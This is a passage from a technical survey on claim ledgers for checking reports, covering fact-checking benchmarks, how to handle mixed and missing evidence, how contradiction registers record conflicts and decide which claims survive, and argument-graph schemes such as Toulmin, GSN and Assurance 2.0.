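Chen and colleagues compare the agent with three simple methods, whose accuracy is a weak benchmark. The best method without an agent, a classifier that works from word frequencies, has a reported accuracy of 0.383, slightly below the 0.385 from answering "supports" every time. The classifier has a higher macro-F1 (0.303 against 0.139) because the constant answer gets nothing right on three of the labels. But the classifier's flags carry little information, since 65% of the 1,585 claims it flagged were faulty, compared with 61% of all claims.

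The agent clearly beats these methods, but a language model that reads the evidence should beat word counts with or without a ledger. Isolating the ledger's effect would require asking the same model to label the same packets with a plain question and no ledger format. The study doesn't include this comparison or name the agent's model. The agent's accuracy of 0.676 therefore reflects the combined performance of one model and one workflow.

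*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a different procedure. For each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, every method received the same evidence, mixed with passages written for other claims. The plain method was one call to a small open model, which chose among four labels. In the structured method, called a Tribunal, two roles propose quotations for and against the claim, and code checks that each quotation is real. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without seeing which side it was meant to help. Code enters the accepted findings in a ledger and derives the verdict from them, or abstains.

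| Method (same 9-billion-parameter model) | Correct out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One plain call | 186 |
| Majority vote of five plain calls | 196 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 |
| Plain call, replaced by the Tribunal's verdict when it reaches one | 195 |

The Tribunal scored lowest because it abstained on almost half of the claims. Used as a second opinion, it helped about as much as asking the plain question five times, at a similar cost, and its three-point gain is small enough to be chance. Unlike a vote, the Tribunal leaves quotations that a person can check, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not assess whether the accepted quotations justified the verdicts. On this evidence, the case for a ledger has to rest on the record it leaves rather than on better labels.

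A larger model did not help either. A version with 27 billion parameters got 156 claims right with a plain call, 30 fewer than the smaller one, mostly because it answered "not enough information" 151 times instead of 93. When it did commit to a verdict, it was right slightly more often (81% against 75%). Even reordering the passages and taking a vote changed whether the answer was right on 8% of claims. As with the citation checkers, the result depends partly on the model, so the ledger should record which model assigned each label. (All the models in this study were modest open ones with their reasoning mode switched off.)

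### Why mixed evidence is so hard to label

Fact-checking systems often do poorly on mixed evidence. In Pavlíček and colleagues' study, the small model got seven of the 45 conflicting cases right, the larger model got one, and the Tribunal got none. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports F1 scores for ten methods on AVeriTeC. The highest score on conflicting evidence was 0.22, compared with 0.14 for random guessing. The paper suggests that the conflicting-evidence label is poorly specified, and attributes most failures across its datasets to problems with the annotations.

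Models also tend to pick a side when given evidence for both. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled as conflicting, along with the annotators' own evidence, so a failed search could not be the cause. Four recent models answered "supports" or "refutes" on 21% to 48% of the claims, even though the instructions described the conflicting label in detail, told the models not to reduce such cases to one side, and gave three worked examples. When the prompt only named the four labels, the rate rose to between 59% and 64%. A ledger's written definition of "mixed evidence" can therefore greatly affect how often models pick a side.

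One of Xu's cases concerns the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes the claim for healthy people but includes a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, so a high confidence score does not rule out contrary evidence in the same packet. Some readers would defend "refutes" because the claim is worded generally. Xu accepts that nobody has independently validated the conflicting labels and makes no claim about how common the error is outside the datasets.

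The models often seem to detect the conflict. Xu asked them in a separate conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two models whose answers met validity conditions set in advance answered yes on about two thirds of the claims where they had wrongly picked a side, and on less than 12% of the claims where picking a side was correct. This suggests asking separately whether there is evidence on each side and what the overall verdict is, and recording both answers. When Xu tried a version of this, with models breaking the claim down before giving a verdict, the error became less common for three of the four, but part of the improvement came from labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting.

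Models also picked a side when the correct label was "not enough information", often at similar rates. Xu treats the two errors separately because they need different remedies. A better search may supply missing evidence, but it cannot resolve a conflict already in the packet.

### What counts as missing evidence

"Missing evidence" can mean an empty field, an off-topic passage, or a relevant passage that does not establish the claim. The last is the most dangerous for a ledger, because a passage that shares the claim's subject and vocabulary looks like support.

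Test datasets don't always include that case. FEVER's annotators recorded evidence sentences only for supported and refuted claims (*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*, 2020), so anyone who needs evidence to go with "not enough information" (NEI) has to construct it. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) shows how much the method of construction matters. Its testing protocol is called NEI-CAP.

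Qiu, Han and Huang built several versions of SciFact that differ only in the evidence attached to the "not enough information" (NEI) claims. One version uses a fixed placeholder, another uses a random unrelated passage, and a third uses irrelevant sentences from predictable positions in a document. Of the two hard versions, one uses passages that a keyword search ranks highly but that don't settle the claim, and the other uses irrelevant sentences from the cited paper. They then trained a small classifier on one version and tested it on the others.

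When trained and tested on placeholders, the classifier had an F1 of 1.000 on the NEI (not enough information) label, but it scored exactly 0 on both hard versions. The same happened with three different classifiers, each trained five times. Two annotators also confirmed that the evidence was insufficient in a set of hard cases, and 54 of these served as a final test.

| Evidence attached to NEI claims in training | Hard cases recognised as insufficient |
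|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0% |
| Predictable positions | 0% |
| Random unrelated passages | 22% |
| Sentences from the cited paper | 68% |
| Keyword near-misses | 69% |
| Mixture of all five | 92% |

Most of the errors were false "supported" labels. Under the rule used by Chen and colleagues, those claims would get no flag.

Larger language models don't necessarily have this weakness at first, but training can introduce it. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, recognised 96% of the hard cases without any training on the task, partly because it overused the NEI label. It recognised 1% after training on placeholders and 86% after training on the full mixture. Qiu and colleagues tested only one such model, and 54 cases are too few for fine comparisons, but the gap between 96% and 1% is much too large to be chance.

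They recommend reporting results separately for each kind of insufficient evidence. The ledger study's single F1 of 0.599 for missing evidence doesn't show whether the agent can handle near-misses. A ledger could at least distinguish "nothing on file" from "something on file that falls short", and a program can check the first without judgement. Finer categories may not be worth recording, because the annotators agreed well on whether a hard case was insufficient (0.74 on the chance-corrected scale) but much less on the type (0.36).

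### Finding the evidence to be labelled

In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the evidence. In CLAIM-BENCH, an earlier benchmark presented in *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025), models had to find it themselves. Four PhD students marked the claims in 100 AI papers from 2024 and linked each one to its evidence elsewhere in the paper, and six models then had to do the same.

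The best F1 was 0.59 for finding claims (Claude 3.5) and 0.47 for finding evidence (GPT-4-Turbo). Precision was the main problem with evidence. GPT-4-Turbo found 69% of the passages the students had marked, but only 34% of the passages it returned were ones the students had marked. Asking about one claim at a time produced many more claim-evidence pairs, but also more false matches. Claude 3.5 returned 639 pairs this way, up from 250 when it processed the whole paper at once. The prompts also told models to grade each piece of evidence as strong, moderate or weak, but the benchmark does not score those grades.

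All six models are long out of date, so their scores are of little use for judging current systems. The human results are still more relevant. When a second group of annotators marked 30 of the papers again, agreement was fairly good on which sentences were claims (0.66 on the chance-corrected scale) but only 0.30 on which were evidence. Javaji and colleagues point out that a claim can have several valid pieces of evidence and annotators often chose different ones. Two careful reviewers could therefore start from different passages and reach different labels for the same claim. The ledger has to store the exact passages behind each label so that such disagreements can be traced.

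## Contradiction state: recording conflicts and deciding which claims survive them

The label "mixed evidence" shows that the evidence on file points both ways, but not which items disagree, whether anyone has looked into it, or what they concluded. In Chen and colleagues' workflow, a claim with this label goes back to its author, who needs those details. A ledger therefore needs a separate place to record the conflict.

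### What a conflict record contains

A conflict belongs to two items at once. Suppose the ledger stores it only as a note on claim C1, that model M solves 62% of benchmark B. A reader who starts from the rerun that got 55% will not see the note, and whoever settles the conflict has to remember to update both entries. A contradiction register gives each conflict a record of its own, and both items link to that record. For the invented example it might look like this:

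| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| First item | C1: M solves 62% of B |
| Scope and date | March 2026; attempts per problem not stated |
| Second item | E2: independent rerun, 55% |
| Scope and date | May 2026; one attempt per problem |
| Found by | Automatic comparison, 3 June 2026 |
| Status | Open |
| Reason for settlement | None yet |

*crtx-store 0.1.1*, a storage library for AI memory, stores part of this. Its code defines a contradiction record with references to the two items, a type, a status, a note and two dates. The status can be "unresolved", "interpreted" (explained but still open) or "resolved". The code requires a written note for the last two, and it closes a conflict only if the request names the evidence and a person who currently has the authority to close it. The record has no field for who found the conflict. Each new note overwrites the previous one, so the record alone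 doesn't show earlier explanations of the conflict.

Another library, *Crate claim_ledger*, keeps contradiction records separate from its judgments of support. *Omni-Decision* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for an agent that answers questions from video, audio and web pages. When a new observation contradicts recorded evidence, the program keeps both sources in a list of unresolved conflicts, and the ledger does not count as ready for an answer until the list is empty. The list helps the agent decide what to do next, but it holds only open conflicts and exists for a single task, so it leaves no lasting record of settled conflicts.

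### Differences in time, scope and definition

Two statements conflict only if they cannot both be true. Compatible scores can look like a conflict for several reasons, such as a difference in the number of attempts per problem.

| What differs | Example | What would remove the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 55% in January, 62% in March | A date and model version in each claim |
| Scope | 55% with one attempt, 62% with five | The number of attempts in each claim |
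| Definition | One team counts half-right answers as solved | A definition of "solved" in each claim |
| Identity | Two different models have the name M | A full identifier for each model |

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes conflicts caused by change over time from misinformation by whether each piece of evidence was true at some point. Its example of a shared name is "Jordan", which could refer to the basketball player or a university teacher.

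The differences are harder to see in science because papers often leave them out of the sentence that states the result. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the antibiotic colistin. One claim is that a certain threshold correctly identifies susceptible bacteria in Greek intensive care units. Another is that the same threshold misclassifies 30% of resistant samples in a Thai study. A standard contradiction detector would flag the pair, although geography, bacterial strain and laboratory method may explain the disagreement. The paper therefore separates direct contradiction from contextual contradiction, and lists 13 kinds of difference that a system can name as the explanation.

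It is not clear how well any system can identify contextual contradictions. A model trained for the task had an F1 score of 0.52 when training and test pairs could come from the same articles, but 0.40 when they couldn't. Part of the higher score came from memorizing articles. The labels are also weak evidence, because a small language model produced most of them. A model from another family agreed with only 64% of the labels, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.20.

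Numerical claims need a further check because two measurements of the same thing rarely match exactly. *Traxia* (2026), a proposal for scientific publishing by AI agents, counts two claims as contradictory only if one implies that the other is false and their confidence intervals do not overlap. In the running example, whether the two scores count as contradictory depends on the size of the benchmark. With 100 problems, the usual 95% intervals are roughly 52% to 72% for the original run and 45% to 65% for the rerun, so the scores are not contradictory under this rule. With 2,000 problems, the intervals are about 60% to 64% and 53% to 57%, so they are. The rule is cautious, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant.

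Language models can also suggest how two seemingly contradictory statements could both be true. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models on this task and found that longer reasoning was associated with less successful explanations. Even a good explanation is a guess until someone checks it. A guess such as "The rerun probably used fewer attempts" belongs in the note of an open conflict. The evaluation settings, if they confirm it, would be the reason for closing the conflict.

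Whether two claims conflict is sometimes a matter of judgement. *Semantic Commit* (2025), which classifies conflicts in AI memory as direct, ambiguous or absent, acknowledges that one person may see a conflict where another sees none. Real disagreement between sources is also common, and careful wording won't remove it. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) reports a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google returned conflicting evidence.

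### How MELD handles a contradiction

In *MELD*, Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol for AI agents that each keep their own memory and send claims to one another. When a claim arrives, the receiving memory checks six rules in order and applies the first that fits.

| Step | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The incoming claim is stale or no longer active | Reject it |
| 2 | No active claim on file has the same key or a similarity of at least 0.12 | Insert it as new |
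| 3 | An inference model finds that it contradicts the closest match | Record a conflict |
| 4 | It has the same key and a compatible context | Merge the two |
| 5 | Similarity is at least 0.90, the context is compatible, and the sender has no less authority than the existing claim | Merge the two |
| 6 | None of the above | Link them as related |

The key is a code computed from a claim's wording and scope. A model measures similarity by turning sentences into vectors and comparing their directions. The context covers the scope, the period of validity and how fresh the information is.

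Lovén and colleagues illustrate the rules with a company whose European memory holds the claim "Customer data must be retained for seven years". A European agent sends a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.93, and step 5 merges it. The American branch sends the same rule for the United States, and step 6 links the two rules but keeps them separate because their scopes differ. Then a European team sends "Customer data must be deleted after two years". The similarity is 0.86 and the inference model classifies the pair as a contradiction, so step 3 links the two claims and leaves both active.

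MELD doesn't choose between conflicting claims because none of its three signals (key, similarity and inference) indicates which is true. In the example, both rules may be real duties, one to keep records and one to erase personal data. If the newer claim always won, any later message could remove an earlier one. Lovén and colleagues suggest settling conflicts afterwards by authority, then date, then weight of evidence, but they don't automate this and regard the right order as an open question. In their example, a European authority later overrules the two-year rule, and the overruled claim stays on file.

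Step 3 also comes before any comparison of contexts, so MELD can record a "conflict" between two claims that differ only in scope. The link stores both contexts so that someone can check later whether the claims contradict each other. Until then, an open conflict in MELD is only a possible contradiction.

#### What the tests found

The main test used 104 pairs of claims, 26 of which were contradictions. MELD found 96% of the contradictions (25 of 26), and 76% of its conflict flags were right, which implies about eight false alarms. It merged one of the 78 pairs it should have kept apart.

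Much of this depends on the low threshold in step 2. An earlier version checked for conflicts only in pairs with a similarity of at least 0.90, and it found just 23% of the contradictions. Two claims can contradict each other in very different words, as in "the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium" and "most of the Sun's mass is carbon". Checking such pairs too did not increase the rate of false merges.

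Lovén and colleagues wrote the pairs themselves and tuned the thresholds on nine pairs about the same kinds of facts. They also tried 48 pairs from a question-answering dataset. The inference model flagged all eight contradictions, but it also flagged 13 of the other 40 pairs, so only 38% of its flags were right. With only eight contradictions tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 30%. It makes sense to lean towards flagging, because a false merge can hide a disagreement, whereas a false flag takes some of a reviewer's time. But a register filled this way could consist mostly of false alarms.

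Another test applied different status changes to copies of a memory that had lost contact with each other. After reconnecting, MELD's copies agreed on each claim's status in 30 of 30 trials, compared with 11 of 30 when copies kept whichever change arrived last. MELD's copies agree because it orders the statuses (active, deprecated, overruled, revoked) and always applies the one furthest along. The test did not measure whether claims were overruled correctly.

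The links are less stable than the statuses. MELD checks an incoming claim against one existing claim, or occasionally two, so a claim that contradicts three others may get only one conflict link. The links also vary with the order in which claims arrive. When Lovén and colleagues delivered the same 16 claims in 200 random orders, they got 177 different combinations of links. Two teams could therefore hold the same claims but record different conflicts between them.

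### Ranking the values, as in Wikidata

Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers edit, ranks each value instead of linking two values. The rank is preferred, normal (the default) or deprecated. Simple queries return the preferred values or, if there are none, the normal ones. They leave out deprecated values, which stay in the database so that nobody adds the same error again. Editors can attach a reason to a deprecated or preferred rank.

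The ranks treat old values and wrong values differently. If a city has population figures from 2011 and 2021, editors give the newer one the preferred rank and leave the older one at normal, because it was correct for its date. They deprecate a figure only if it was never right. (In MELD, "deprecated" instead marks a duplicate that another claim has replaced.)

Under this scheme, both benchmark scores would start at normal rank, and a query would return 62% and 55% together. If someone showed that the rerun was faulty, an editor would deprecate the 55% score and give the reason. A new version of M would get its own score at preferred rank.

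This is simple and gives people a default answer without deleting anything, but it doesn't record the conflict. Two values ranked normal may contradict each other, like two birth dates for one person, or may both be correct, like the names of two children, and the ranks look the same in both cases. A ledger could usefully have both ranks, to determine what a casual reader sees first, and conflict records, to explain why.

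### Four values instead of true and false

Many databases would store the standing of C1 in a single true/false field. The logician Nuel Belnap argued in 1977 that a computer with several sources of information needs four values: true, false, both and neither. These values describe what the sources have told the computer, not whether the claim is true.

| Evidence on file | Belnap's value | A single true/false field |
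|---|---|---|
| Only the log with 62% | True | True |
| Only the rerun with 55% | False | False |
| The log and the rerun | Both | Whatever somebody entered last |
| Nothing | Neither | The default setting |

The single field loses information in the last two rows. In the third row, it ends up false if the log arrives before the rerun and true if it arrives after, even though the evidence is the same. Allowing the field to be empty would fix the last row but not the third. Two fields, one recording whether there is evidence for the claim and the other whether there is evidence against it, cover all four cases.

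Belnap's values correspond roughly to the labels supports, contradicts, mixed evidence and missing evidence. In classical logic a contradiction implies every other statement, so one disputed benchmark score would let a program "prove" anything. Belnap worked out rules for reasoning with his values so that a contradiction affects only the statements that depend on it. A statement "P and Q" has support if both parts do, and it has evidence against it if at least one part does.

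These rules can give odd results for compound claims. Suppose P is the disputed score on benchmark B, and Q is a score on benchmark D with no evidence for or against it. "P and Q" has no support, because Q has none, but it has evidence against it, because P does. Its value is therefore simply false, which hides that P is in dispute and Q is untested. This is another reason to split compound sentences before labelling them.

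The value "both" doesn't show which side has the better case or what would settle the matter, so the ledger also has to record objections to the evidence.

### Working out which claims survive

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to decide which arguments to accept based only on which ones attack which, regardless of their content. His argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a list of attacks between them. A set S defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker. F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension, the most cautious set of arguments to accept, is the result of starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly until the set stops changing.

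Suppose the two evaluations turn out to have used the same number of attempts, so the conflict is real. There are three arguments:

- C1: the evaluation log shows that M solves 62% of B.
- R: the independent rerun got 55%, so the 62% is wrong.
- W: the rerun used the wrong settings and cut off long answers.

R attacks C1, and W attacks R. The calculation goes as follows:

F(∅) = {W}

F({W}) = {W, C1}

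F({W, C1}) = {W, C1}

In the first round only W is accepted, because nothing attacks it. In the second round C1 is accepted too, because W defends it against R, its only attacker. The third round changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {W, C1}. R stays out because an accepted argument attacks it, and C1 is said, in the standard term, to be reinstated.

Now remove W and let the two scores attack each other. Each has an attacker and the empty set attacks nothing, so F(∅) = ∅ and the calculation stops at once. Neither score is accepted, and neither is rejected. (Dung also defined less cautious rules, under which a reader could accept either score but not both.)

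| Attacks on file | Grounded extension | Standing of C1 |
|---|---|---|
| R attacks C1 | {R} | Rejected |
| R attacks C1, W attacks R | {W, C1} | Reinstated |
| C1 and R attack each other | ∅ | Undecided |
| C1 and R attack each other, W attacks R | {W, C1} | Reinstated |

The first and third rows describe the same evidence and differ only in whether the attack goes one way or both. A one-way attack assumes that the rerun is better than the original run. That assumption needs a justification, such as an independent team having less reason to favour M. Without one, the attack should go both ways and C1 should stay undecided.

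Another weakness of the method is that an attack counts in full however poor its evidence is, so anyone who enters "the rerun is unreliable" and gets no reply has defeated the rerun. A ledger should therefore require evidence for attacks as well as claims. Reinstating a claim also does not confirm it. With the rerun defeated, C1 again rests on one log and an unchecked answer key, and nobody has independently confirmed the 62%.

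Because the outcome follows from the recorded attacks, a program can recompute it quickly whenever they change. If somebody later shows that the rerun's settings were right, that argument defeats W, and C1 loses its defence without anyone having to reopen the case. MELD has no equivalent, because its statuses only move in one direction. Lovén and colleagues list republishing a claim among the ways to correct a mistake. Truth maintenance programs instead recorded which sets of assumptions cannot all be true together.

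### How well AI agents find contradictions

None of these methods helps with a conflict that nobody has noticed. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a test of finding such conflicts, called Contradiction Audit. They divided the documentation of 16 open-source software projects into passages of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words). A language model, GPT-5.6, then rewrote a few sentences in some passages so that they contradicted another passage. For example, one passage says that Python's atan2 function returns radians, and the edited passage says degrees.

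Each project got 20 such contradictions, half within one file and half across two. Four separate runs of GPT-5.6 had to agree that the edited text read naturally, did not contradict itself, and conflicted with its partner, and that a model could not spot it from memory. Unrelated passages then brought the collection to 160 passages in the easier version and 320 in the harder one. The agents could open a passage by number or search for exact words.

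Qi and colleagues were mainly testing their own system, ScaleMAS, in which agents post findings to a shared store, search it, and cite one another's posts.

| Model and collection | Agents | Contradictions found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 160 passages | 1 | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 160 passages | 16 | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 160 passages | 128 | 50.9% |
| Claude-5-Sonnet, 320 passages | 1 | 10.6% |
| Claude-5-Sonnet, 320 passages | 8 | 57.5% |

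A single agent with the stronger model found about two contradictions in 20, and eight agents found between 11 and 12. Adding agents is not enough on its own, since two other ways of organising a group never found more than 7% of the contradictions with the smaller model, even with 128 agents. Both sent every agent the whole group's output, so each had more and more to read. How ScaleMAS ranks posts also matters. With eight agents, it found 23.1% of the contradictions when searches favoured posts that other agents had cited, and 9.7% when they ranked posts by matching words alone.

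Single agents probably scored low more because they read too little than because they reasoned badly. An agent could take at most 250 actions, fewer than the 320 passages in the harder version. A lone agent with the stronger model used the reading and search tools 131 times on average, so it cannot have opened even half of the passages in full. It also had to replace most of its history with a short summary every few turns, so it could easily have lost an early detail by the time it reached the contradicting passage. MELD's inference model caught nearly all the contradictions when it was given both sentences. Those pairs were short and simple, but the contrast suggests that bringing the two statements together is a large part of the problem. A claim ledger may help because it has already reduced long documents to short claims that a program can compare.

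The scoring is generous because a contradiction counts as found if a reported pair includes the edited passage, even if the other passage is the wrong one, and there is no penalty for false reports. An agent that paired up all 320 passages at random and reported the 160 pairs would score 100%. The agent was told to report pairs it was confident of, so this isn't what happened, but the published scores don't show how many false reports a person would have to read. The contradictions are also artificial. Real ones may be vaguer, or may turn out to be differences in version or scope, which Qi and colleagues tried to exclude by leaving out changelogs and release notes.

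### The cost of comparing every pair

The surest way to find contradictions is to compare every pair of claims, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n claims. As a rough guide to the time involved, MELD's inference model takes 19.4 milliseconds per pair on a modest processor.

| Claims | Pairs | Time at 19.4 ms per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 1.6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 2.7 hours |
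| 10,000 | about 50 million | 11 days |
| 527,907 (all the claims in BioDivergence) | about 139 billion | 86 years |

For a single report, then, computing time is a minor obstacle and false alarms are a bigger one. If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of the pairs among 1,000 claims, somebody would have to review about 5,000 supposed conflicts.

Designers therefore narrow down the pairs first. Hossain and colleagues looked for claims with similar meanings in the same field, ranked them by signs of disagreement such as negation, and kept 50,000 pairs. *solo-steward 0.11.5*, another memory library, uses fast rules to discard pairs that obviously can't conflict before calling a language model. *totalreclaw-core 2.4.0* sets a soft limit of 20 candidates for each person or thing a claim is about. MELD scans all active claims for similarity, which takes about 4 milliseconds per 1,000 claims, and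 runs the slower inference model on only one or two pairs.

Each filter can also throw out a real contradiction. A limit of 20 may be harmless for an obscure topic but far too low for a model that appears in half the claims of a report. Filters based on shared words will miss some contradictions between claims that use different words. The register should therefore record which pairs a person or program has compared, and by what method. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a claim with no recorded conflicts agrees with the rest of the ledger or was never checked.

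## Argument graphs with claims, assumptions, warrants and evidence as nodes

A conflict record links two items that cannot both be true, but people often accept the same evidence and disagree about what it shows. Suppose a report argues that model M can fix bugs in real software projects because it solves 62% of the short programming problems in benchmark B. A critic might accept the 62% figure but reject the conclusion. An argument graph can record this disagreement if it represents the step from evidence to claim as its own node.

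### Toulmin's six elements

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described such steps in his 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*. Formal logic divides an argument into premises and a conclusion, but Toulmin thought most practical arguments needed finer divisions and named six elements (Verheij, 2009, *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*). The middle column below is Toulmin's own example.

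| Element | Harry's nationality | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | M can fix bugs in real software projects |
| Datum | Harry was born in Bermuda | M solves 62% of benchmark B |
| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | A model that scores well on B can generally fix real bugs |
| Backing | Statutes and other legal provisions | A study comparing earlier models' scores on B with their work on real bugs |
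| Qualifier | Presumably | Probably |
| Rebuttal | His parents were aliens, or he became an American | M saw B's problems during training |

The datum is given in reply to "What have you got to go on?" The warrant, given in reply to "How do you get there?", is a general rule rather than another fact about Harry. Because the rule holds only "generally", the claim needs a qualifier. Backing is needed when somebody questions the rule itself, and a rebuttal specifies circumstances in which the rule does not apply.

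The same statement can have different roles in different arguments. The 62% is the datum in this table, but it is also claim C1 in the ledger, where the evaluation log supports it. A graph can show both steps (C4 is the new claim about real bugs):

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| E1: evaluation log, 62% | Supports | C1: M solves 62% of B |
| E2: independent rerun, 55% | Attacks | C1 |
| A1: the answer key of B is right | Assumption of | C1 |
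| C1 | Supports, by way of the warrant | C4: M can fix bugs in real projects |
| Study of earlier models | Supports | The warrant |
| M saw B's problems during training | Attacks | The step from C1 to C4 |

### What the warrant node exposes

If the report cited the log after both claims, the two links would look the same, since both would lead to a real file containing the right number. But C1 only requires the scoring program to count correct answers properly, while C4 also requires success on short problems to carry over to large projects. When the warrants are written down, a reviewer can see that C4 depends on a much more doubtful rule. Without a warrant node, a reviewer who doubts that rule has to attach the objection to the log, which is accurate, or to C4, which may be true for other reasons.

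The warrant also shows what kind of check the claim needs. Toulmin notes that warrants of similar form can have very different backing. For example, the warrant that a Bermudan is British is backed by law, while the warrant that a whale is a mammal is backed by biological classification. A reviewer would check C1 by reading the scoring code but would need results from real projects to check C4.

Toulmin also separates a datum from a fact that merely rules out an exception. Harry's birth in Bermuda is a reason to think he is British. The fact that his parents were not aliens removes a doubt but would not by itself suggest British nationality. Similarly, proof that M never saw B's problems in training is not by itself a reason to think M can fix real bugs. A graph that labels both kinds of fact "supports" makes C4 look better supported than it is.

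Recording warrants raises two practical problems. First, people use the word "warrant" for different things. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) argues that those who adopted Toulmin's scheme often distorted the concept. Second, the backing for a warrant is also a claim and may need its own evidence and warrant. This chain has to stop somewhere, and it seems reasonable to stop at a rule the reviewers accept, or to label the rule as an assumption.

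### Notations from safety engineering

Safety engineers use similar graphs to write assurance cases. An assurance case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a particular use in a particular environment. (A safety case, which needs renewal as the system changes, is an assurance case about safety.)

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines GSN, a widely shared way of drawing these arguments. In GSN, a "goal" is a claim, a "solution" is a reference to evidence, and a "strategy" describes how a goal follows from the goals below it. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own nodes. Witulski (2016), in a presentation on radiation and spacecraft parts, calls a strategy an "inference" and a justification a "rationale". Toulmin's warrant could be recorded as either a strategy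 or a justification.

An author can also leave the warrant out. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for drawing software, lists a direct link from one goal to another as permitted. The graph then shows that one claim supports another without explaining why. SCSC's guidance lists "leaps of faith" as a common structural error.

The 2021 version of GSN added ways to show objections. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. In the GSN vocabulary published by fortiss, a German research institute, a defeater is a goal or solution that can challenge any other element, including a strategy or an assumption. The critic of C4 could therefore challenge the step from the evidence to the claim without disputing the score.

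Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a simpler scheme. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes its "argument" node as a bridging rule from evidence or subclaims to the claim, which makes it close to a warrant. Bloomfield and Rushby built Assurance 2.0 on CAE. Their framework includes side claims, which hold the justification or assumptions behind a step, as well as defeaters and reusable templates called theories.

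According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), people building a case should also search systematically for defeaters and keep a record in the finished case of those they have answered. They can write counterclaims or whole counter-cases, which should reduce the tendency to look only for support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes several ways to resolve a defeater. The author may add new claims, add evidence, or judge that the doubt doesn't apply. If the doubt is that M saw B's problems in training, the author could add a search of the training data as evidence, or show that B appeared only after training ended.

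*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that, under Assurance 2.0, somebody must accept the remaining doubts (unresolved defeaters) before the case is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an example from a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which there was evidence that misuse could be detected but doubt about whether it would be detected in time. Bloomfield and Rushby's method sets that doubt aside and weighs only the other evidence. The resulting score covers the ability to detect misuse but not the speed, so anyone who relies on it needs to see the doubt as well.

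### Micropublications

Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014), in *Micropublications*, adapted Toulmin's model for biomedical papers. They cite an analysis of more than 300 publications on one neuromuscular disorder. It found reviews that presented statements as facts, although the chains of citations behind those statements led back to no evidence. Nanopublications don't solve this problem, because they leave out the evidence itself.

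A micropublication can be as small as a statement with its attribution, or include the whole argument for and against the statement. "Supports" links run from the data to the statement and from the method to the data. For C1, the log would be the data and the evaluation procedure would be the method, so a reader can trace C1 past the cited paper to the procedure that produced the numbers. "Challenges" links may be direct or indirect. If somebody challenges the log, a program can infer an indirect challenge to C1.

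Clark and colleagues leave warrant and backing nodes out of their micropublications model because what serves as backing in one publication can serve as a warrant in another. This makes sense given how they use the terms, because they call a paraphrase of an earlier finding a warrant and the cited paper its backing, and those roles shift from paper to paper. But Toulmin's warrant is the general rule behind a step in an argument, and micropublications have no dedicated place for it.

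The "supports" link is also transitive, so if the log supports C1 and C1 supports C4, the log supports C4. This is useful for tracing a claim back to its data. But because the links don't record how strong the support is, the weak step from benchmark problems to real bugs looks as firm as the step from the log to the score.

| Scheme | Main nodes | Where the reason for a step goes | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
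| GSN | Goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions, justifications | Strategy or justification, if the author adds one | Defeaters |
| Assurance 2.0 | Claims, arguments, evidence, side claims, defeaters | Argument and side claim | Defeaters, kept once answered |
| Micropublications | Statements, data, methods, references | No dedicated node | Challenge links |

### A language model drafts and fixed rules decide

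All of these schemes need someone to build the graph. In Moghaddam's design for regulated decisions, a language model drafts it. Its nodes represent claims, evidence, assumptions, inferences, uncertainty and rules. A rule node holds a legal or policy requirement and often serves as the warrant. In an invented benefits case, the claim might be that an applicant's income is low enough to qualify, the rule would be the legal limit, the evidence would be a payslip, and an assumption might be that the applicant has no other income.

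The system first organises the people, events and relationships in the case and retrieves passages from authoritative documents. The language model then drafts a graph in a fixed format, citing at least one retrieved passage for each claim. A validator that does not use a language model checks the draft against five conditions. If the draft passes, the system stores it with its provenance. If it fails, the system reports which conditions the draft broke, and the model or a person revises it.

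Moghaddam argues that the design itself keeps unsupported claims out of the record. This is true in a narrow sense, because the validator checks the graph's structure. The last column below shows faults that could still pass validation.

| Condition | What the validator requires | Fault that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence | Each claim has a link to evidence or the label "assumption" | The passage does not support the claim |
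| Admissible evidence | The evidence comes from an authorised type of source | The authorised document is wrong |
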